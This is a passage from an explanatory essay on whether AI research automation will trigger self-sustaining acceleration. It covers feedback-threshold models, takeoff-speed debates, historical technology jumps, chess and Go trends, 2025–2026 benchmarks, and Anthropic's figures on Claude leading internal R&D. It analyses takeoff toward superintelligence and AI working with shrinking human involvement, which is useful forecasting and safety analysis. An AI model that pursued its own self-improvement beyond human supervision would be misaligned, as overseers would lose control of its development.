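Nobody has measured that effect directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 percent per point. To average 15 percent, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

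The true average may be lower than 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that speeding up people's tasks helps research less than it seems to, because people's work is only one part of research. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

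But the recent effect of each point can be larger than the average. If research productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four points raised it by 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

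The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithmic efficiency at the frontier grows between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled every year, 2.5-fold growth would raise the threshold to 18 percent, while tenfold growth would lower it to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold because laboratories would be putting in more work for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

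The calibration makes it unlikely that AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out that the latest models had crossed the threshold for doing so.

### Burtsev's critical boundary

Burtsev uses a reproduction number to compare two effects of a small gain in AI's ability to do research. He measures this ability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The gain makes later research more productive by an amount g, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which makes later research less productive by an amount s. The reproduction number is R = g/s, and gains amplify themselves when R is above 1.

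The feedback gain g is the help AI could give if laboratories used all its contributions, multiplied by the fraction of those contributions that reaches the next model after testing and integration. In the basic model, adding researchers or computers speeds up progress but doesn't change R, because the gains and the harder problems both arrive sooner.

In Burtsev's illustration, capability x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research difficulty is s = 2/(1 − x), so it rises from 2 today to 4 at human level and 10 at superintelligence. These are chosen values, not measurements. If g also stays constant, which is simpler than Burtsev's own model, R equals g(1 − x)/2:

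| Capability x | R if g = 3 | R if g = 5 | R if g jumps from 1 to 5 at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 (human level) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 before, 1.25 after |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If g = 3, AI progress is already amplifying itself, but this stops at x = 1/3, before AI reaches human level. If g = 5, the amplification continues until x = 0.6, and AI reaches human level before then without affecting it.

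The trigger view holds only if g makes a large jump at human level. To start amplification at x = 0.5, g must rise above 4, and to sustain it until superintelligence, above 10. A defender of the trigger view must therefore explain why AI's usefulness to research would suddenly multiply when machines match people.

In Burtsev's own simulations, g rises gradually because laboratories can use a growing fraction of AI's contributions. He first chose a baseline in which human-level AI takes 24 years without any feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and then added feedback of different strengths. The ranges for R in this table follow from his formula:

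| Greatest possible g | Values of x where R is above 1 | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | None | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. When the maximum g is 3, amplification starts and ends before AI reaches human level, but it halves the time needed to get there. In the last two rows, amplification starts immediately and is still under way when AI reaches human level.

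Human-level AI doesn't start the amplification in any of these simulations, partly because of how Burtsev set them up. He assumed that laboratories can use half of AI's potential contribution today and about 99 percent at human level, with most of the rise coming early. No one has measured this fraction. If most of the contribution became usable only as AI neared human level, the results would support the trigger view more.

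The time between generations of models also limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to reach the next model, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. Adding researchers cannot make it grow faster than that. Progress also gets harder as each approach nears its limit, so a period of amplification eventually ends. A new kind of AI system could raise that limit and start another period, so there may be several periods instead of one Singularity.

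Amplification can also happen across several companies when none of them has it alone. Suppose that an advance at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further advance there and, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs, 0.4 of one at the other. Feedback within each laboratory is below 1, but each advance leads to 1.1 further advances across the two, so the total grows by 10 percent every cycle. Someone who measured feedback inside a single company could therefore miss the onset of amplification. In one of Burtsev's simulations, an open network of this kind gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for secretive laboratories that put in more effort.

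### A reason for a late surge

Automation can provide the jump that the trigger view needs. Suppose that machines take over a share f of research work and do it at no cost in time, while people need as long as before for the rest. Research then takes only 1 − f of the original time, so it goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The second set of speeds in the table replaces the assumption of no time with one in which machines take a tenth as long as people:

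| Share of research automated | Speed-up if machines take no time | Speed-up if machines take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 |

If machines do their share of the work instantly, automating the first half of research only doubles its speed, but going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies its speed by ten. The last tasks to be automated would be those at which people stay better than AI for longest. AI could therefore improve steadily for years with only a modest effect on research, until it matched people at the remaining tasks and progress sped up sharply. This is a good argument for the trigger view, as long as "human level" means the level of AI researchers at their own work.

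The surge and the onset can still come at different times. Suppose that in Burtsev's example, the automated share rises steadily from zero at x = 0 to 100 percent at human level. If machines take no time, g is 2/(1 − 2x) and R is (1 − x)/(1 − 2x). R starts at 1, reaches 1.5 at x = 0.25 and 5.5 at x = 0.45. Self-amplification therefore begins almost at once but strengthens most just before machines match people. Someone tracking only the overall speed of research might notice just the surge and conclude that human-level AI had caused all of the acceleration.

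The argument depends heavily on how long automated work takes. If machines need a tenth of the time people do, raising the automated share of research from 90 to 99 percent makes research less than twice as fast. Running experiments on computers also takes time, which better researchers can't always shorten.

Automation also stops adding speed once machines do everything. After that, progress can accelerate only if the machines improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore model the size of a software-driven explosion as depending on three things, which are the initial speed-up from full automation, the returns to further software research, and how close software already is to fundamental limits on efficiency. They estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion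 would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year. That would be a large change, but much smaller than the runaway Good described.

### Computing power, experiments and data

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If artificial researchers have ideas much faster than laboratories can test them, the pace of experiments will limit progress.

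How much limited computing power holds back AI research depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose that, with computing power fixed, research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred times as many artificial researchers would then do ten times as much research. But if every idea needs its own experiment, extra researchers would add nothing once the computers were fully occupied. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by comparing how laboratories used labour and computing power as their prices changed, but the results were inconclusive.

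Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute and algorithmic quality are both 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to benefit from the better algorithms. Doubling compute as well raises capability to 400.

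If real progress worked like this, an acceleration driven only by software would soon stop. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected ever larger computers. A laboratory that could not get more computing power would have reason to look for algorithms that worked well without it, as many universities already do.

The supply of new computers depends partly on politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In Burtsev's model, a shortage of computers can prevent companies from running systems they already know how to build, even if it doesn't change R. In one version, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. If companies have twice the computing power needed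 for human-level AI when the software reaches that level, the shortage delays only superintelligence. If they have three quarters of what is needed, it delays human-level AI too.

Data could be another bottleneck. Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering probably helps only once, since developers cannot remove the same bad text twice. But companies may be able to keep adding tasks for models to practise on, and AI could help create them. Other researchers argue nearly the opposite about past progress, that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data.

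Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated from interviews that people's improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and the returns to their work diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is a weak basis for predicting how later models will do.

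### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits to argue against a sudden takeoff. He accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic model research, but he expects friction to use up much of the gain. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and thinks that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

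One source of friction is that AI agents do best when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. Lambert thinks the best researchers have a harder task, making many ideas work together in one system. He says that in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, more than 90 percent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Automatic methods of designing AI models caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but he says they never changed how he did his job. He expects language models to do more than those methods did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

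Lambert also doubts that companies can direct thousands of agents at one problem. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar solutions, and people still have to supervise them. A researcher can gain a lot by giving work to three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but he thinks few people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He supports this with Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. The speed-ups in the automation table follow the same law, so they surge if machines can eventually do everything but reach a ceiling if some of the work always needs people.

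He considers company politics a smaller obstacle. Leaders have to decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to let AI systems run billions of dollars' worth of it without human involvement.

Lambert thinks that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that keeps running without losing efficiency. But in the models of Cunningham and Burtsev, losses prevent self-amplification only if they bring R below 1. If AI could contribute enough to make g equal to 6 in Burtsev's example, and laboratories lost half of that contribution, g would be 3 and R would still start at 1.5. Lambert's better point is that losses grow as companies use more agents, because the agents repeat one another's work. The NanoGPT result fits this, but most of his evidence comes from his own experience of building models, and nobody has measured how quickly the losses grow.

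Lambert's prediction of linear progress also depends on how progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues treat each additional ECI point as the same percentage gain in capability, so a straight line on that index is exponential growth in capability as they define it. Someone could agree with Lambert about the test scores and still describe the progress as exponential.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

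The 9 percent estimate implies that the software loop supplies about 0.6 of the total of 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback through the economy, such as the investment loop that Altman described, could supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues left this feedback out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower. Including it would require five more elasticities, such as how much a gain in capability raises output. They add that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so for now this loop depends more on investors' expectations than on what AI earns.

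Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration alone: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Automation will probably reach the chip production loop last, although it has the highest odds.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines software, other kinds of research and the economy in one model. Advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

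In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. Full automation of software research would be a clear trigger in that case, but it would not require human-level AI in the strict sense, because the machines would need to match people only at software research and could remain far worse at most other work.

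## AI progress before and after machines match people

Where a model places the change of pace depends on its assumptions, so the three views also need checking against fields where machines have already caught up with people. Machines passed the best human players at chess and Go years ago, and they passed trained people at one standard test of image recognition. More recent tests cover abilities closer to those needed for AI research.

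### Christiano's test

Much of the theoretical dispute is about the years just before the most powerful AI arrives. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would speed up economic growth almost as much, so the strongest AI would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. His test for this scenario, which he called a slow takeoff, is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

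Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in 2026. Nordhaus puts the Singularity at 20 percent, so even a "slow" takeoff would nearly meet his definition before its fastest part began. Bostrom, by contrast, called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days, according to AI Impacts. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but gives a fast one about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

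Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff does not specify when AI reaches human level. If machines matched people in 2035, and output then doubled in four years and later doubled again in one year, the takeoff would be slow by his definition, but human-level AI could still have started it. A slow takeoff is evidence against the view that human-level AI starts the Singularity only if growth picks up well before machines match people.

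Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a small difference in technology can make a very large difference in results. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but producing hardly any power. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in computer Go. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval is slow. He therefore thinks world output will stay near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

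His reactor example supports the idea of a threshold, but that threshold need not be human ability. A reactor goes critical when each fission causes at least one more on average, and Burtsev sets the same condition for AI research.

The test could also count gradual AI development as a fast takeoff, according to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, because AI makes up so little of the economy at first. Suppose that AI produces 0.1 percent of world output and that its output quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. The first one-year doubling of total output begins after about four and a half years. In the four years before that, total output grows by only two-thirds, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the growth rate of AI's output never changes.

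### Chimpanzees and humans

People who expect a sudden change often cite human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and have similar brains, but only humans build power stations and spacecraft. Evolution had time to add relatively few genes after the split, so Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability. If AI development works the same way, a system slightly below human level might contribute about as little to research as a chimpanzee would. That would support the trigger view, which treats human level as special.

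Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. Those abilities contribute little to a chimpanzee's survival, so a simple change that greatly improved them could go unused for a long time. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find the simple improvements early, and usefulness should then rise fairly steadily.

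In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo doubts both parts of this reply. He gives about a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make animals such as chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 percent that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to AI. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. If an overlooked idea works better with more computing power, it could also cause a bigger jump the later someone finds it.

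Ngo also suggests why culture might have taken off suddenly even if evolution missed nothing. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it passes through about twenty. So a small improvement in memory or attention can double how long a group keeps what it has learned. Ngo calls his arguments speculative, and they moved him only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff.

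Quintin Pope also attributes the human leap to culture in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that individual brains improved continuously, and that progress sped up once people could pass knowledge from one generation to the next. Language models train on that accumulated knowledge from the start. If Pope is right, AI will not make the same leap when it reaches human level, because it has already received most of the benefit of that knowledge.

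The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a reason to take sudden change seriously, but a poor guide to when it would happen. It is also a single case, and both sides explain it by pointing to differences between evolution and engineering.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

There are many more cases to study in engineering. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for technologies that had improved abruptly. The researchers collected likely examples, found measures with historical records, and extended the earlier trend in each to calculate how many years early an advance had arrived. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600, then reached 800 five years later. The trend predicted 610, so the advance was 190 units above the trend, or 95 years early.

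The researchers counted an advance as a jump if it came at least 10 years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large jump if it came at least 100 years ahead. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the advance to stand out. In 38 trends, they found 88 jumps caused by 63 events. Only ten of those events caused a jump that was both large and robust, and about a third of the trends contained such a jump.

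That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. A separate study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, which would lower the share to 8 percent.

Some of the ten events show how gradual progress can produce a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. That aircraft crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI research might have a similar threshold. A laboratory may gain little from a system that needs a researcher's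 help every hour and a great deal from one that can finish a project alone, even if it is only somewhat better.

Grace also found that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. The growth rate changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material broke the trend in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If this pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect progress to remain faster than before.

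Other findings favour Christiano. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. Measures of overall performance were smoother than measures of secondary features. This fits the view that competition makes progress steady, because people who care about a measure take the easy gains as soon as they can. Companies compete hard over the general ability of their AI systems, so that ability should improve more smoothly than most things. However, Grace's categories are loose, and she presents the patterns as first observations.

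In one of her cases, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships followed a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

### Chess after Deep Blue

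Chess is the best-documented case of machines passing people, because players and programs have numerical ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level, around 1957, to the level of the best human player. The early ratings come from poor sources, but the gap between those levels was clearly wide.

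IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although winning one match does not make a program the better player overall. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, above Kasparov's 2,851 and every human rating up to 2020. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the point when programs overtook people a year earlier, with a different program.

In 1984, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had a rating of 1,631, and in July 2020 the best had 3,558. The top rating rose by an average of 58 points a year in the 22 years before Rybka passed Kasparov, and by 47 points a year in the 14 years after. A player rated 50 points higher than an opponent should get about 57 percent of the points in a long match. On average, each year's best program was modestly better than the previous year's, both before and after programs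 passed people.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports only one notable departure from steady progress between 1984 and 2018, a jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress. The jump came two years after machines matched people at chess, and it did not begin a faster trend. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 percent of the recent gains to more computing power and the rest to better algorithms, which people were still writing.

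Chess programs became far better than people without their progress speeding up. By the Elo rating formula, the best program of 2020 would get about 98 percent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his highest rating. Steady progress produced that gap in 14 years, so a large lead over people is not evidence that machines improved faster after passing them.

### Go and image recognition

Go also took a long time. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind announced a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. In five months, AlphaGo had gained the equivalent of about 360 points on the chess rating scale, or roughly seven years of progress in chess programs.

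This looks like the break that the trigger view predicts, but DeepMind had also changed the training method so that the new version learned only by playing against itself. Self-play is a feedback loop, since each improvement gives the program a stronger opponent, but the loop started with random moves, far below the level of a human beginner. In chess, AlphaZero used the same method and reached a rating just below 3,500 in 2017, according to its creators. The best conventional program was rated 3,529 two years later. Self-play therefore put Go programs far ahead of their predecessors but left a chess program fairly close to the existing trend.

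Machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to compare programs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one, in about 2015.

That puts the untrained human level at about 2012, the year of AlexNet, a neural network that led many researchers to use deep learning. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives AlexNet's error rate as 16.4 percent, when no team in the previous two years had got below 25 percent. AI Impacts did not count this as a jump of ten or more years' progress, though two years of results are a short trend. Human level and a new method arrived almost together, but the new method better explains the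 rapid progress that followed, because labelling pictures as well as an untrained person does not help anyone design a better neural network.

### Tests of general ability in 2025 and 2026

Large AI models have more varied abilities than a chess program, including some that AI research uses. Several measures of these abilities changed enormously between 2025 and September 2026, but the measures themselves changed too:

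| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Values differ slightly between editions |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) | Too few long tasks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 50 problems at first, then a corrected set of 43 |
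| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, after the March 2026 release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Score depends on the software around the model |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most useful of these for detecting a change of pace, because it has no maximum score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Epoch's later data, which run to September 2026, show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 did 13 months earlier, a rise of about 16 points a year. The pace therefore increased in 2024 and has changed little since.

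METR's time horizon shows a similar change. It measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months. Those estimates still imply faster growth than before 2024. However, the ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence, because they cover many of the same models.

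The time horizon has become hard to measure just when it would be most useful. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. The published figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound, so nobody can tell from this series whether progress sped up in mid-2026. The scale also has no point that corresponds to human level, since people can work on a project for years.

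The change in 2024 came too early to be caused by broadly human-level AI. A change in training methods fits the timing better. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Companies train such models by rewarding them for correct solutions, and the models work through a problem in many steps before they answer. April 2024 is slightly too early for this explanation, but a date from a fitted trend line can easily be off by several months. Companies were also spending much more on computing power, which would have raised scores even without new methods.

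Claude reached a narrower kind of parity between May 2025 and April 2026, when it passed the speedup that a skilled researcher could achieve on Anthropic's test of AI training code. The ECI shows no clear bend during that time or in the following five months, but the period is too short to rule one out, given the lag between generations of models.

### Scores that run out of room

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems that Epoch published in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4 and later solved the remaining one, so the test can no longer measure progress.

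Percentages exaggerate changes of pace in the middle of such a climb. Suppose the odds of solving a typical problem rose by about 60 percent every month for 14 months. The score would go from 5 to about 98 percent, but it would stay below 20 percent for the first three months, rise from 20 to 80 in the next six, and climb more slowly after that. Someone who saw only the middle six months might mistake this steady underlying improvement for a takeoff.

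ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model available at the test's release in March 2026 scored 0.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. Scores rose this quickly while the models were still below human level.

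On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair comparison with other models. Whether AI matched people on this test in September 2026 therefore depends on whether one counts the model alone or with the software its maker designed for it. In either case, scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the test cannot measure whether progress speeds up after that point.

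### Parity where it could matter

Defenders of the trigger view have a good reply to the evidence from chess. A program that plays better than Kasparov cannot write a better chess program, design a faster chip or improve a training method. Matching people at chess or at labelling pictures therefore completes no feedback loop, and nobody should have expected chess progress to speed up in 2006. Only parity with people at AI research would test the trigger view, and by September 2026 no one had a record of progress both before and after that point.

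This reply saves the trigger view by narrowing it. If parity matters only in AI research, then matching people does not speed up progress by itself, and Walsh was right to doubt that human intelligence is a natural tipping point. The trigger view becomes a claim about one occupation, whose tasks machines are mastering at different times. This narrower view is close to the feedback-threshold view, except that its defenders expect the feedback to become strong enough only when machines can do the whole job.

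The ECI record can't settle that disagreement, because the slope of a capability curve doesn't show its cause. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 15 percent more effective compute per ECI point, that growth would add about 16 points a year, close to what Epoch measured. Cheaper hardware and higher spending would account for a little over half of that gain, and better algorithms for the rest.

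Both estimates are rough, so the close match may be luck, but it shows that the recent pace can be explained without self-sustaining acceleration. It does not show that AI contributed little, since AI may have helped to find the better algorithms. Suppose AI doubled the output of a laboratory's researchers in a year when new ideas became twice as hard to find. Progress would be as fast as if AI had contributed nothing and ideas had become no harder to find. But if the laboratory stopped using its models for research, progress would slow sharply in the first case and continue unchanged in the second.

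## Measurements of AI's share in AI research

An AI company could find out how much its progress depends on its own models by doing research without them for a while, but the experiment would be expensive and no company is known to have run it. The evidence comes instead from company records, a few controlled trials and some tests of whether AI agents can do research alone, and nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

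### Code, surveys and tasks at Anthropic

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. Before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80 percent. Other companies report similar changes. Tom's Hardware reports that AI wrote 75 percent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn.

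In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The later figures are even larger. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes documents that Anthropic filed before a planned public share sale. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. This figure and the earlier eightfold one may not measure quite the same thing. Even if they do, Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive between spring and summer.

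Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the filing does not define a "contribution" or specify how much of Claude's code reaches users without human changes. The figures come from Anthropic's own systems, and no outside party has verified several of the company's operating measures. The figures also help advertise Claude Code, which Anthropic sells.

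The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration comes from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) was more critical of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research.

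Tests on specific tasks avoid some of these problems, but the size of Claude's speedups on Anthropic's training-code test depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The 52-fold speedup of April 2026 does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster.

In another experiment, Claude agents did a whole research project on whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model performs better than its weak supervisor when trained on correct answers, and Anthropic measured success by how much of that gap the researchers closed. Two people closed about 23 percent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

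Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, had scored 51 percent.

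This comparison favours Claude, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. If good and bad human choices were equally common, Claude's suggestions would therefore be rated better about 42 percent of the time. The improvement between models is better evidence than either score, though it still relies on one Claude model rating another.

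### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

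Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

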